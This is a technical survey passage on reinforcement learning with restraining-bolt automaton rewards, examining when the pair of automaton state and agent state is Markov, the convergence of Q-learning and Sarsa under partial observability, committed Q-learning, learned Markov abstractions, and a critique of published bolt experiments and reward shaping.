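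The reactive policy "go left, then offer a cola" is optimal, with a value of $0.9-0.1=0.8$, compared with 0.45 for going right. But Q-learning uses a single entry for offering a cola at a table to evaluate both rooms, so going left always looks worse by 0.1 and the agent learns to go right. An optimal reactive policy exists here, but contrary to Theorem 6, the agent does not find it by learning on the reduced product.

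Walsh and colleagues use a grid world whose state consists of two coordinates, a colour and a counter to illustrate how much each kind of abstraction can leave out. Preserving the optimal action values requires both coordinates and the colour, while preserving the best action and its value requires only the coordinates. A single coordinate is enough to identify the best action, but standard planning on that coordinate alone yields a suboptimal policy. Using the less demanding criteria generally requires knowing the optimal values first, whereas the Markov condition can be checked from the transition probabilities alone.

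A designer who has those probabilities can also find out what information is missing from $(q,s)$. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give an algorithm that takes any grouping of states and refines it as little as possible until states in the same group have matching transition probabilities. In the coin game, it would split the group $(q_0,\mathit{play})$ by the value of $h$ and leave the other groups unchanged, so one extra bit from the bolt would be enough. But the algorithm requires a model of the joint process, which neither the agent nor the bolt has.

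### When the condition nearly holds

Small violations of the condition cause only limited losses. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest change in the probability of any set of next pairs $(q',s')$ that changing $l$ can cause, for fixed $q$, $s$ and $a$. Suppose rewards are never negative, and let $M=R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, an upper limit on the discounted total. Let $D$ be the largest difference that $l$ can make to an optimal action value. The change in probabilities accounts for at most $\varepsilon M$ of this difference, and differences in later values account for at most $\gamma D$. So $D\le\varepsilon M+\gamma D$, which gives $D\le\varepsilon M/(1-\gamma)$.

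Now pick one possible $l$ for each pair $(q,s)$ and let the agent always take the action that is best for that $l$. If the actual configuration is different, the action falls short of the best one by at most $2D$. Over an endless run, these shortfalls add up to at most

$$\frac{2D}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;\frac{2\varepsilon M}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ the bound is $200\,\varepsilon M$, which is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.005. The actual loss may be far smaller, as it is when the hidden fluents change the next automaton state but not the value of reaching it. In the coin game, $h$ determines whether a guess succeeds, so $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the bound is uninformative.

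## What learners find when the condition fails

When a hidden fluent affects what happens next, the pair $(q,s)$ is an incomplete observation. An agent can still run Q-learning on it, and the estimates often converge. But the values they converge to depend on how the agent explored, and the policy that looks best under them may be poor.

### The limit of Q-learning

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, worked out what happens when an agent treats its observations as if they were states. They assume that the agent follows one fixed policy while it learns, and that this policy gives every action a positive probability. Under this policy the hidden process must be ergodic, which means roughly that it keeps returning to all its states with stable long-run frequencies. The step sizes must meet the usual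 conditions and never increase. In the notation of the bolt, the table then converges with probability 1 to the solution of

$$Q(q,s,a)=\sum_l w(l\mid q,s,a)\sum_{q',s'}P(q',s'\mid q,s,l,a)\,\bigl[R''(q,s,a,q',s')+\gamma\max_b Q(q',s',b)\bigr].$$

The weight $w(l\mid q,s,a)$ is the long-run fraction of times that the configuration is $l$ when the agent takes action $a$ in $(q,s)$. If the Markov condition holds, the inner sum is the same for every $l$, so the weights make no difference and the limit is correct. Otherwise, Q-learning solves a decision process that depends partly on the exploring policy.

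Some later proofs replace the fixed policy with the weaker assumption that the whole process is stationary and ergodic. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) drops stationarity too, and bounds the error for an agent whose summary of the past is not Markov. Convergence is therefore common, but it is harder to determine how good the limit is.

In the hidden-coin game, suppose a new game begins with a new toss after each right guess, and the agent counts only rewards from the current game. If it explores by guessing 0 or 1 with equal probability, $h$ has each value half of the time when the agent guesses. Each action then appears to succeed with probability 1/2, so both estimates converge to 0.909, the value of guessing at random. But the greedy policy repeats one guess and earns only 0.5 on average. The problem is not visible in the table,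 because the estimates are stable and match the rewards the agent received while exploring.

### Estimates that shift with the policy

In a Markov decision process, the exploring policy affects how fast Q-learning converges but not the values it converges to. In the coin game, it also affects those values. Suppose the agent guesses 1 nine times out of ten. It then needs an average of 1.1 guesses to finish a game when $h=1$ and ten when $h=0$. So 90% of its guesses occur in games where $h=0$, and guessing 1 appears to succeed only 10% of the time.

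Sarsa's estimates shift for the same reason, and also because Sarsa evaluates the agent's own behaviour. The table gives the limits of both algorithms for three fixed policies. Singh and colleagues prove a convergence result for TD(0), an algorithm that evaluates a fixed policy. The Sarsa figures follow from that result if one treats each observation-action pair as a single observation.

| Probability of guessing 1 | Share of guesses made when $h=1$ | Q-learning: value of 0 / value of 1 | Sarsa: value of 0 / value of 1 |
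|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.901 / 0.989 | 0.657 / 0.962 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.909 / 0.909 | 0.909 / 0.909 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.989 / 0.901 | 0.962 / 0.657 |

Whichever action the agent prefers does worse than the other. An agent that mostly takes the action with the higher estimate will therefore keep switching between the two, and whenever it stops learning, its greedy policy earns 0.5. If the probability of each action instead varies smoothly with the estimates, the agent can settle where the two estimates are equal, choosing at random and earning 0.909.

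*Action Value Based Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Perkins, 2001) describes other problems in which neither Q-learning nor Sarsa(λ) can settle on any policy. Sarsa(λ) is a version of Sarsa that spreads each reward over several earlier steps. In these problems, no policy is greedy with respect to the action values that the algorithm learns while following that policy.

An agent can also abandon the best reactive policy after finding it. *An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games* (Pendrith and McGarity, 1997) describes an episode with two choices. The first choice brings no reward and always leads to the same observation, but the reward for the second depends on both choices.

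| | Second choice 0 | Second choice 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice 0 | 1 | −2 |
| First choice 1 | 0 | 2 |

The best policy chooses 1 both times and earns 2. One-step Q-learning assigns the same value to both first choices because they lead to the same observation, so the agent makes them about equally often. At the second step, action 0 then earns 0.5 on average and action 1 earns 0, so the agent switches to 0 even if it began with the best policy. From then on it earns either 0 or 1. The example confirmed a conjecture from the 1994 paper that Q-learning cannot in general find the best deterministic reactive policy. Pendrith and McGarity extend the result to updates that look any fixed number of steps ahead, and to TD(λ) for $\lambda<1$.

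They also prove that, without discounting, the best reactive policy is stable under Monte Carlo learning, so an agent that has found it will keep it. This method estimates an action's value from the total reward after the first visit to an observation in each episode. Worse policies can also be stable. In the example, choosing 0 both times earns 1, and changing either choice alone lowers the reward to 0 or −2.

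With discounting, which the bolt problem uses, even the best policy can be unstable. Perkins fixes this by discounting every reward from the start of the episode instead of from the visit to the observation. The stable policies are then exactly the locally optimal ones, meaning those that can't be improved by changing the action at a single observation. He conjectures that his algorithm always converges, but proves only that any policy it converges to is locally optimal.

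Learners often do better in practice than these examples suggest. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Q-learning often performs poorly with incomplete observations, but Loch and Singh found in experiments that Sarsa(λ) often does very well. Their results cover only the problems they tested, so they don't guarantee similar performance for an agent with a bolt.

### How much a reactive policy can lose

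When observations are incomplete, there may be no reactive policy that has the highest value at every observation, although there is one when states are fully observed. The best reactive policy therefore has to mean the one with the highest value from the start of the run, which is also how De Giacomo and colleagues measure policies in the bolt problem.

Even this policy may be far from optimal. Singh and colleagues give an example with two hidden states that look the same. In one state, action A earns a reward $R$ and leads to the other state. There, B earns $R$ and leads back. The wrong action earns $-R$ and changes nothing. With $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the values are as follows:

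| Policy | Discounted total |
|---|---|
| Choose with sight of the state | 10 |
| Alternate A and B, with the worst start | 8 |
| Choose at random | 0 |
| Repeat one action, with the best start | −8 |

All these differences grow in proportion to $R$, so there is no general limit on what an agent loses by giving up memory or random choice. Singh and colleagues conclude that performance is not guaranteed to degrade gracefully as observations become less Markov. The bound in $\varepsilon$ is consistent with this because it applies to small violations of the Markov condition, and here the hidden state completely determines the next reward.

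As Perkins notes, Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best reactive policy is NP-hard, even for someone who knows all the transition probabilities and rewards. An efficient algorithm that always succeeds is therefore unlikely to exist, and any guarantee needs some assumption about the environment.

### Committed Q-learning

Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026), in *Commit to the Bit*, give an algorithm with such a guarantee. Their setting suits the bolt, because the hidden state $(q,s,l)$ determines the observation $(q,s)$. Instead of single actions, the agent chooses among a finite set of options, each a fixed probability distribution over actions. In the coin game, the options might be "guess 0", "guess 1" and "guess at random". Committed Q-learning runs as follows:

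1. When the agent enters a new pair $(q,s)$, it picks an option $\omega$ at random, and every option has a positive probability.
2. It draws an action from $\omega$ and observes the reward $r$ and the next pair $(q',s')$.
3. It moves $Q(q,s,\omega)$ towards $r+\max_{\omega'}Q(q',s',\omega')$.
4. If the pair has not changed, the agent keeps $\omega$ and returns to step 2. Otherwise it returns to step 1.

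Apart from the options, only step 4 differs from ordinary Q-learning, which would make a fresh choice after every step. A corridor shows why this matters. It has $k$ positions that look the same, each step to the right inside it costs 1, and leaving at the far end earns $k$. An agent that commits to going right makes $k$ moves, one of which leaves the corridor. Its estimate therefore satisfies

$$Q=\frac{k-1}{k}\,(-1+Q)+\frac1k\,k,$$

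which gives $Q=1$. This is exactly the value of going right from the entrance, and the entrance is where the agent needs the estimate to decide whether to go in. If the agent instead chose left or right at random at each step, most of its moves would take place near the entrance. For $k=5$, only one in 15 moves to the right would leave the corridor, compared with one in five for the committed agent, so going right would look much worse than it is.

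Eberhard and colleagues tested the algorithm in corridors of different lengths, with 1,000 random seeds. Ordinary Q-learning made no progress even in very short corridors, while the committed version quickly found the optimal policy. The experiment is small and uses a problem built to show the difference, and most of the support for the algorithm comes from the theorem.

By the theorem, the estimates converge with probability 1 if every policy eventually ends the episode, every option has a positive probability in every pair, and the step size at time $t$ has the form $\tau_1/(t+\tau_2)$. The environment must also be rewire-robust for the greedy policy to be the best reactive one.

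A rewiring changes which hidden states the agent arrives in when it enters a new observation. It can only redistribute arrivals among the kinds that already occur. It doesn't change the probability of moving from each hidden state to each observation, or anything that happens while the observation stays the same. An environment is rewire-robust if every policy that is optimal after some rewiring is also optimal in the original environment. In the corridor, for example, if the agent can enter at several positions, going right remains the best policy after a rewiring swaps those entrances.

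The proof uses environments that Eberhard and colleagues call quasi-Markov, where the agent always enters a given observation with the same probabilities over its hidden states. In these environments, the correct value for an observation is its average value on entry, and Q-learning with commitment finds it. In any other environment, the estimates converge to the values of a quasi-Markov rewiring, where every entry to an observation has the average distribution over hidden states that the exploring policy produces. Rewire-robustness guarantees that the optimal policy for the rewiring is also optimal in the original environment. This assumption is strictly weaker than the one earlier convergence results needed, that optimal action values are the same for all hidden states behind an observation.

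### The committed agent and the bolt

The coin game meets the assumptions if each wrong guess ends the game with probability 0.1, which has the same effect on expected reward as $\gamma=0.9$, and a right guess also ends it. The agent always enters $(q_0,\mathit{play})$ with $h$ equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the game is quasi-Markov. If the agent commits to guessing 0 and $h=1$, it makes ten wrong guesses on average before the game ends. With both values of $h$ equally likely, one in 11 of the guesses made under this commitment is right, compared with one in two for ordinary Q-learning with uniform exploration. The estimate for each fixed guess converges to 0.835, and the estimate for guessing at random converges to 0.909, so the greedy policy guesses at random, which is the best an agent without memory can do.

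This success can disappear if the robot has to return to the bar for another cup after each refusal. Its observation changes on the way, so it makes a new choice every time it reaches the table. With uniform exploration, "tea", "coffee" and "either at random" all appear to succeed half of the time, and the agent may again settle on offering the same refused drink forever. The environment is no longer rewire-robust, because "always offer tea" is optimal in a rewiring where the robot always returns to the bar with a guest who wants tea, but not in the original environment.

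Commitment also makes no difference in the earlier example with two rooms, where the robot should go left and offer a cola. The robot spends only one step at the table, so it has nothing to commit to. Swapping the rooms' entrances changes which way it should go, so this environment isn't rewire-robust either. Commitment helps only while $(q,s)$ stays the same for several steps. A robot that moves around a room changes $s$ at almost every step, while a guest's age or taste stays the same across many $(q,s)$ pairs.

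A bolt-equipped agent can therefore learn the best reactive policy by Committed Q-learning if its episodes end, its set of options contains the right mixtures, and the full product is rewire-robust. Nobody can check rewire-robustness from the bolt's formulas alone, because it concerns the hidden dynamics. Eberhard and colleagues leave open how large the set of options has to be and what happens when rewire-robustness holds only approximately. They expect the analysis to apply to endless discounted runs with minor changes.

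Even when all its requirements are met, committed Q-learning has a weaker guarantee than the 2019 theorem. It guarantees only the best policy without memory, which earns 0.909 in the coin game, whereas Theorem 6 guarantees a policy as good as any that uses the whole history of pairs $(q,s)$, which would earn 0.95. The two guarantees are the same under the Markov condition.

### Remembering recent observations

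An agent can recover the missing 0.041 by remembering its last guess, because a failed guess reveals $h$. If the observation includes the previous pair and action, the Markov condition holds again in every situation where the agent can still earn a reward, and ordinary Q-learning finds the policy worth 0.95.

Kara and Yüksel (2021) study this remedy for partially observable processes in general. They prove that Q-learning on a fixed window of recent observations and actions converges under mild ergodicity assumptions about the exploration phase. The resulting policy is nearly optimal if the process also has filter stability, which means that the effect of the agent's initial belief fades as new observations arrive. The error bounds depend on the window's length.

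A longer window requires more data. Perkins tested his Monte Carlo algorithm on a grid world with 11 squares, where the agent could see only whether the squares to its left and right were open. He ran it 100 times with each of three memory setups. Without memory, all runs had settled on a locally optimal policy by episode 4,551. When the agent also remembered the previous observation, the last run settled after about 3.6 million episodes. When the agent instead controlled a two-state memory, some runs had not settled after 10 million episodes. The average value of the policies levelled off much sooner, after about 1,000 episodes without memory and 10,000 with it.

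Recent observations may also be the wrong ones to keep. In the T-maze, a standard test problem, a signal at the entrance tells the agent whether to turn up or down at the far end of a long corridor. A window of recent observations would have to be as long as the corridor, but remembering just the first observation and the current one is enough. Eberhard and colleagues point out that this memory makes the environment rewire-robust, so Committed Q-learning would find the optimal policy. The observation is still not Markov, because the agent cannot tell how far along the corridor it is.

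### Regular decision processes

An automaton can store a fact for any length of time and discard the rest. In 2019 Brafman and De Giacomo used this idea to define regular decision processes, where both rewards and transitions may depend on the history, but only in ways that a finite automaton can track. *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes*, by Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo, represents the dynamics of such a process with a finite-state machine that reads the history so far and outputs the probabilities of the next observation and reward for each action. The NMRDPs of Bacchus and colleagues are simpler because only their rewards depend on history.

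The machine's state is an example of what Ronca and colleagues call a Markov abstraction, which is a function $\alpha$ from histories to a finite set of states such that

$$\alpha(h_1)=\alpha(h_2)\quad\text{implies}\quad D(o,r\mid h_1,a)=D(o,r\mid h_2,a)$$

for every action $a$, observation $o$ and reward $r$, where $D$ gives the probabilities of what comes next, including the end of the episode. The condition covers both of the requirements that Cipollone separates. For a bolt-equipped agent, each observation is a pair $(q,s)$, and $\alpha(h)$ takes the place of that pair as the state on which the agent learns.

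A policy that is optimal on the abstract states is optimal among all policies that use the history, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum on the abstract states is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in the original process. The 2019 theorem was meant to provide this same guarantee.

A partially observable process has a Markov abstraction if the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs (probability distributions over the hidden states). In the coin game there are three possible beliefs about $h$ in $(q_0,\mathit{play})$: both values are equally likely, $h$ is certainly 0, or $h$ is certainly 1. Suppose instead that a guest accepts only one of ten drinks. A window covering nine guesses has a billion possible contents, but there are only 1,023 sets of drinks she might still want.

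The joint process that De Giacomo and colleagues assume is finite, but it can still produce infinitely many beliefs. Suppose a guest either likes or dislikes the robot, and her attitude never changes. She smiles at 60% of its visits if she likes it and at 40% if she dislikes it. The probability that she smiles at the next visit depends on the number of past visits with a smile minus the number without one. That difference can be any whole number, so finite memory is not enough to track the exact probabilities, even though the guest has only two possible hidden attitudes.

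### Learning the memory from data

The agent need not know $\alpha$ in advance. Ronca and colleagues combine an automaton learner, which builds the abstraction, with an ordinary reinforcement learner that acts on the part already built. The automaton learner divides its states into "safe" states, which it has confirmed, and "candidates", which lie just beyond them. Each episode runs as follows:

1. While the history leads to a safe state, the reinforcement learner chooses the actions.
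2. When the history reaches a candidate, the agent acts uniformly at random until the episode ends.
3. The automaton learner uses the episode to compare what follows each candidate with what follows each safe state.
4. If a candidate's futures match those of a safe state, the learner merges the two. If they differ from those of every safe state, the candidate becomes safe, and the learner adds new candidates for whatever can happen next.

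In the coin game, the histories "no guess yet" and "0 has failed" both end in $(q_0,\mathit{play})$. But guessing 1 succeeds half the time after the first history and always after the second, so with enough episodes the learner puts them in separate states. It can then learn to change its guess and earn 0.95.

For the reinforcement learner, Ronca and colleagues use algorithms such as RMax, which either find a nearly optimal policy within the safe part or visit a candidate within a bounded number of episodes. The agent therefore doesn't have to learn the whole automaton if part of it is enough to act well. The combined method is probably approximately correct (PAC) if both components are. This means that, for any chosen $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the agent finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum with probability at least $1-\delta$, after an amount of experience that depends on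 $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the complexity of the process.

The agent learns from complete episodes of actions, observations and rewards. It needs no record of the fluents or model of the joint process, but it must be able to keep starting new episodes, and episodes must end with probability 1 under every policy. Histories with nearly identical futures take many episodes to tell apart. Learned memory also cannot supply facts that the agent's own experience does not reveal. In the coin game, learned memory raises the value to 0.95, whereas a bolt that senses $h$ and tracks it with a zero-reward formula raises it to 1.

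## The authors' simulations checked against the condition

De Giacomo and colleagues tried the bolt in four simulated worlds: a children's board game, a grid in the style of Minecraft, a small cocktail party and the video game Breakout. In all four, the agent learned to satisfy the bolt's formula without seeing the fluents. Their papers do not state or check the Markov condition. Judging from the features and rules they describe, it holds in the board game and, under natural assumptions, in the grid and at the party, but it fails in Breakout, even though the agent learned to satisfy the formula there.

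### The common set-up

Each experiment connects three programs: the agent, the bolt and a simulator that computes how the world changes. The plan is to train the agent in simulation and then run the learned policy in the real world.

This arrangement requires a simulator that models how the agent's actions affect the fluents. The joint process therefore exists as code in these experiments, although neither the agent nor the bolt has access to that code. The simulator's programmers could have checked the Markov condition directly, at least in the smaller worlds.

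The learner is n-step Sarsa, which adds up the rewards of the next $n$ steps and uses an estimate from its table for the rewards after that. The settings are $n=100$, $\gamma=0.999$ and an exploration rate of 0.2, so the agent picks a random action about one time in five. Episodes end on acceptance, on failure or at a fixed limit on actions. De Giacomo and colleagues report that the trend of the solutions is not sensitive to the parameters.

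These settings fall outside the convergence theorem for Sarsa, which covers one-step updates and requires exploration to fade. However, a long look-ahead helps when observations are incomplete. If an episode lasts at most 100 steps, the agent's update targets never use estimates from its table, so it is in effect using Monte Carlo learning. Pendrith and McGarity found that the best reactive policy is stable under Monte Carlo learning without discounting, and discounting is weak here, since a reward 100 steps away keeps 90% of its value. Good results with these settings are therefore poor evidence that the pair $(q,s)$ is Markov.

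The step limit causes a small violation of the condition in every domain, because neither $q$ nor $s$ includes the number of actions remaining. If the learner treats the cut-off as the end of the task, the same pair $(q, s)$ is worth less late in an episode than early. The effect should be minor if the limit is high, and the table leaves it out.

| Domain and agent | Length of run | Full score | Markov condition |
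|---|---|---|---|
| Sapientino, two cells per colour, moves in any direction | 3 minutes | 14 visits | holds |
| Sapientino, three cells per colour, has to turn | 1 hour | 21 visits | holds |
| Minecraft, moves in any direction | 5 minutes | 10 tasks | holds if resources stay available |
| Minecraft, has to turn | 15 minutes | 10 tasks | holds if resources stay available |
| Cocktail party | 3 minutes | 4 deliveries | holds if guests keep their seats |
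| Breakout, 4×6 bricks, moves and fires | 5 minutes | all columns | fails |
| Breakout, 4×5 bricks, moves only | 1 hour | all columns | fails |

### Sapientino and Minecraft

Sapientino is an educational game for children aged five to eight, who program a small robot to visit matching cells on a board. The simulated board has 5×7 cells, of which 21 are coloured, three in each of seven colours. The agent observes its position and, if it has to turn to change direction, its heading. It can beep to announce a visit. According to slides by De Giacomo and colleagues from October 2018, the agent's own reward is a penalty for leaving the board.

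The bolt senses the colour of the current cell and whether the robot has just beeped. One version of the rule requires the robot to visit two cells of each colour, with the colours in a fixed order, and the other requires it to visit all three. On a fixed board, the colour depends only on the robot's position and the beep only on its last action. The agent's next state and action therefore determine the next fluent configuration, so the Markov condition holds. The assumption about rewards also holds, because the penalty depends only on the agent's position and action.

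The printed formula requires slightly more information than these two features provide. It forbids the robot to beep twice on the same cell, so the bolt must distinguish the three cells of each colour. This does not affect the condition, because position determines the cell. The agent does not need to know the colours, since it only has to learn on which cells a beep moves $q$ forward at each stage.

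The problem is small enough to solve exactly. If every beep out of turn counts as a failure, an automaton for the two-cell rule needs 30 states: four for each colour (no cell visited yet, or one of the three), one for acceptance and one for failure. The episode ends in the last two, which leaves $28\times35=980$ pairs $(q,s)$ for the agent that moves in any direction. The three-cell rule with four headings gives 6,860. Dynamic programming could easily find an optimal policy for either problem to compare with the learned one, but De Giacomo and colleagues report no such calculation.

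Exploration makes this task harder than its size suggests. The robot has five actions, so with an exploration rate of 0.2 it beeps at random on 4% of its steps, usually in the wrong place. Only 13% of 50-step episodes have no random beeps. The published scores come from separate runs without exploration, so random beeps don't affect them.

In the Minecraft domain, the agent has the same features but can also pick up resources and use tools. De Giacomo and colleagues describe each of the ten tasks as a sequence of such actions. Another bolt forbids the agent from picking something up or using a tool when it is not near a resource or tool. If the map is fixed, these fluents depend on the agent's position and last action, as in Sapientino, so the condition holds for the same reason.

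The condition could fail if resources ran out. Suppose the agent collects the only wood on the map and later needs wood for another task. The wood would be permanently gone, but the agent could not see that. The condition would hold only if $q$ showed which resources were gone.

The Minecraft runs are mainly evidence of modularity. De Giacomo and colleagues used the same state representation and learning algorithm as in Sapientino, with new actions, fluents and formulas.

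### The cocktail party

The party simulation reproduces a scenario from RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots, and has two guests, two kinds of drink and two kinds of snack. A full score means that each guest has received one drink and one snack. After about one minute, the robot found a policy that satisfied the bolt's rule.

The guests sit at tables in known positions. If each guest always sits in the same place, the robot's position determines the identity and age of the guest in front of it. Its position and action together determine what it has delivered and to whom, and the automaton records earlier deliveries. The Markov condition then holds, and the robot can learn, without representing age, not to take beer to a certain table.

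Now suppose that the guests, an adult called Anna and a minor called Ben, swap seats at random between episodes. Serving beer at the left table at the start of an episode breaks the rule half the time. The condition also fails for soft drinks. If $q$ shows that Anna has had a drink and the robot brings another to the left table, neither $q$ nor $s$ shows whether it is serving Anna for the second time or Ben for the first.

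But a reactive robot can still get a full score. It can bring a soft drink to the left table, then one to the right table, and do the same with the snacks. Because it always begins on the left, the right table is next whenever exactly one guest has had a drink. During learning, the more often the robot serves the left table first, the better it does by serving the right table second, and vice versa. In the hidden-coin game, by contrast, whichever guess the agent preferred became less successful. So even with reseating, n-step Sarsa might well have reached the full score of 4, which means the score does not show whether the condition held.

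### Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, and the ball removes the bricks it hits. The simulated agent observes the positions of the paddle and ball and the ball's direction, and gets a reward for each brick it hits. In one version of the game, it can also fire straight up to remove bricks. It cannot see the bricks. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest in the July 2018 version of their paper that seeing them might require better sensors than an inexpensive robot has.

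The bolt observes every brick and requires the agent to clear each column before it completes any column further to the right. In their slides, De Giacomo and colleagues write this rule in LDLf as a series of stages in which no column is gone, then only the first, then only the first two, and so on. The automaton therefore tracks how many columns the agent has cleared, but not which bricks are missing from the others.

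The Markov condition clearly fails here. When a ball rises towards a spot in the wall, it bounces back if there is a brick and flies on if there isn't, so the agent's next state depends on a fluent that neither $q$ nor $s$ determines. Before the agent has cleared any column, a wall of six columns with four bricks each can have $15^6$ patterns, or about 11.4 million, although the ball may not be able to produce all of them. Even the agent's own features do not form a Markov decision process on the strict reading of that assumption, so one of the authors' main examples does not fit their definition of the agent.

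The agent's reward causes a second problem in the version with firing. When the ball hits a brick, its change of direction usually shows up in the next agent state, so the reward can still be a function of $s$, $a$ and $s'$. A shot, however, earns a reward only if a brick is left in the column above the paddle. It does not affect the paddle or the ball, and it changes $q$ only if that brick was the last in its column. Two identical transitions can therefore bring different rewards.

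So neither the published proof nor the repaired theorem covers Breakout. One likely reason the agent still succeeded is that the hidden bricks affect how long a good policy takes more than they affect which action is best. An agent that can fire does well by standing under the first unfinished column and shooting until $q$ changes, however many bricks are left. An agent that cannot fire mostly has to follow the ball and send it towards the right column, and it sees every bounce. When merged states have the same best action but different values, an optimal reactive policy can exist, but Q-learning is not guaranteed to find it. Breakout may come close to this case, but none of the runs tests this explanation.

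In the October 2018 slides, De Giacomo and colleagues ask what relationship the agent's features must have to the bolt's for the agent to learn an optimal policy. They answer "None!", because the agent will learn to comply as much as possible anyway. The best experimental support for this answer is Breakout, where the agent learned the rule although the hidden bricks affected its movements and its reward, but this result supports only the claim about compliance. The hidden-coin game refutes the claim that the agent can learn an optimal policy whatever the relationship between the features.

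### Reward shaping with the automaton

The implementation gives part of the bolt's reward before the whole formula is true, which helped the agents find compliant policies. The 2019 paper omits the details for lack of space, but De Giacomo and colleagues explain the method in the July 2018 version.

Each automaton state $q$ gets a number $\Phi(q)$, called its potential, which is higher the fewer transitions separate $q$ from an accepting state. When the automaton moves from $q$ to $q'$, the agent receives the extra reward

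$$\gamma\,\Phi(q')-\Phi(q).$$

For the party, the bolt's reward for the complete task is 1. Suppose the potential starts at 0 and rises by 0.25 with each of the first three correct deliveries. With $\gamma=0.999$, each of these deliveries brings an immediate reward of just under 0.25. The fourth completes the task and ends the episode. If the potential counts as 0 after that, the shaping term for this step is $-0.75$, so the agent receives $1-0.75=0.25$. It therefore gets four rewards of roughly equal size instead of a single reward at the end. If it breaks the rule after two deliveries, it loses the roughly 0.5 it has received so far.

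Over an episode of $N$ steps, the extra rewards cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\gamma^{k-1}\bigl[\gamma\Phi(q_k)-\Phi(q_{k-1})\bigr]=\gamma^N\Phi(q_N)-\Phi(q_0).$$

If the final potential counts as 0, only $-\Phi(q_0)$ remains. This term is the same for every policy, so shaping does not change which policies are best.

The treatment of the final step can change the robot's best choice. Suppose the robot kept its potential when an episode reached the step limit, and the accepting state had potential 1. Ignoring discounting, it could stop after three deliveries and keep 0.75. If the fourth delivery succeeded only 30% of the time and otherwise broke the rule, attempting it would be worth $0.3\times2=0.6$. The robot would do better to stop, even though stopping earns nothing from the bolt's formula.

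According to Theorem 7 of the July 2018 version, shaping with these potentials preserves the optimal policies. The theorem covers Markov decision processes, as does the 1999 result on potential-based shaping by Ng and colleagues that the paper relies on. It therefore applies in the bolt setting only if the reduced product is a Markov decision process, which the proof of Theorem 6 fails to establish.

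The cancellation itself does not require the Markov condition. It works along every individual run, so shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged even in Breakout. The condition is needed for the further step from "the best policy is still the best" to "the agent will learn it". Take Q-learning with a fixed exploring policy on observations that are not Markov. If unshaped learning converges to $Q(q,s,a)$, one can check by substitution in the equation for its limit that shaped learning converges to

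$$Q(q,s,a)-\Phi(q).$$

The subtraction is the same for all actions in a pair, so the agent prefers the same actions and makes the same mistakes. In the hidden-coin game, no potential that depends on $q$ alone could make the agent change its guess.

When the exploring policy changes during learning, as it does in n-step Sarsa, shaping can also affect which policy the agent ends up with. If several policies are stable, early rewards may steer the agent towards one of them. This may have helped in Breakout, where every cleared column moves the automaton closer to acceptance. De Giacomo and colleagues report no runs without shaping, so we cannot tell how much of the success comes from the early rewards.

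### Compliance and optimality in the results

For each domain, De Giacomo and colleagues plot the average reward during learning and the score of the best policy found so far, measured without exploration. They made each run long enough that the agent would always find a policy that satisfies the formula, though they say this policy is generally not optimal. The success of every run is therefore partly a result of the chosen run length. The runs do show that compliant reactive policies exist in these domains and that an ordinary learner can find them within minutes or an hour, with unoptimised code and without using the bolt's features.

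The score leaves out much of what optimality requires. It counts columns, visits, tasks or deliveries, but not the time they take. With $\gamma=0.999$, a policy that satisfies the formula 200 steps later than another loses 18% of the bolt's discounted reward but gets the same score. The plotted score is that of the best policy so far, so it would not fall if the agent found a good policy and then abandoned it, as can happen with incomplete observations. The 2019 paper also does not report how many times the authors repeated each run.

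The high discount factor helps to explain why the agents complied. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a quick route that works 60% of the time and a slow one that always works. If the episode ends at $g$ and the reward is 1, the quick route is worth 0.6 for any $\gamma$. The slow one is worth 0.59 for $\gamma=0.9$ but 0.995 for $\gamma=0.999$. An agent that barely discounts will accept a long delay to avoid breaking the rule. According to the slides, if the agent does not learn to comply, no policy could. That is wrong for $\gamma=0.9$, where the quick route is optimal even though the slow one always complies.

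De Giacomo and colleagues do not compare any run with a known optimum or with an agent that sees the fluents. They say in their slides that the policies may differ from those of an agent with access to all features, but they do not measure the difference. A comparison in Breakout with an agent that sees the bricks would show how much the missing features affect performance. It would not test Theorem 6 directly, because the theorem compares reactive policies only with policies that use the history of pairs $(q,s)$. Testing the theorem would require training Breakout agents with and without a memory of earlier pairs until they stop improving, then comparing their rewards.

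## Later constructions that build on the bolt

Later work uses the restraining bolt to transfer skills between robots, to encode norms and to specify rewards over numerical data. Some of these papers give the agent and the bolt separate features and rely on the 2019 theorem. Others define the formulas over the agent's own state, where older theorems are enough. None of the papers independently proves that an agent does not need the fluents.

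### The restatement of 2020

The 2020 conference summary by De Giacomo and colleagues restates the theorem and cites the 2019 paper for the proof. It omits the joint process over agent states and fluent configurations. According to the summary, the relationship between the agent's states and the fluents is unknown, and the process over $(q,s)$ is a Markov decision process with an unknown transition distribution. The summary therefore makes fewer assumptions than the original and gives no new argument for the theorem. The hidden-coin game is a counterexample to both versions.

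### Imitation through a learned automaton

A designer may be unable to write a formula for a task but have an agent that can perform it. For this case, De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, learn the bolt's automaton from examples:

1. An expert agent performs the task several times and labels each run as good or bad.
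2. The bolt's sensors record each run as a trace of fluent configurations.
3. A learning algorithm finds an automaton that accepts all the good traces and rejects all the bad ones.
4. The bolt attaches a reward to the accepting states, and a second agent, with different features and actions, learns from this bolt.

The third step uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* queries an oracle about whether particular traces are good and whether its current automaton is correct. The expert can't answer these queries, because it knows how to do the task but not which automaton describes it, so the recorded traces serve as the oracle instead. A trace counts as good unless it is recorded as bad, and an automaton counts as correct if it classifies every recorded trace correctly.

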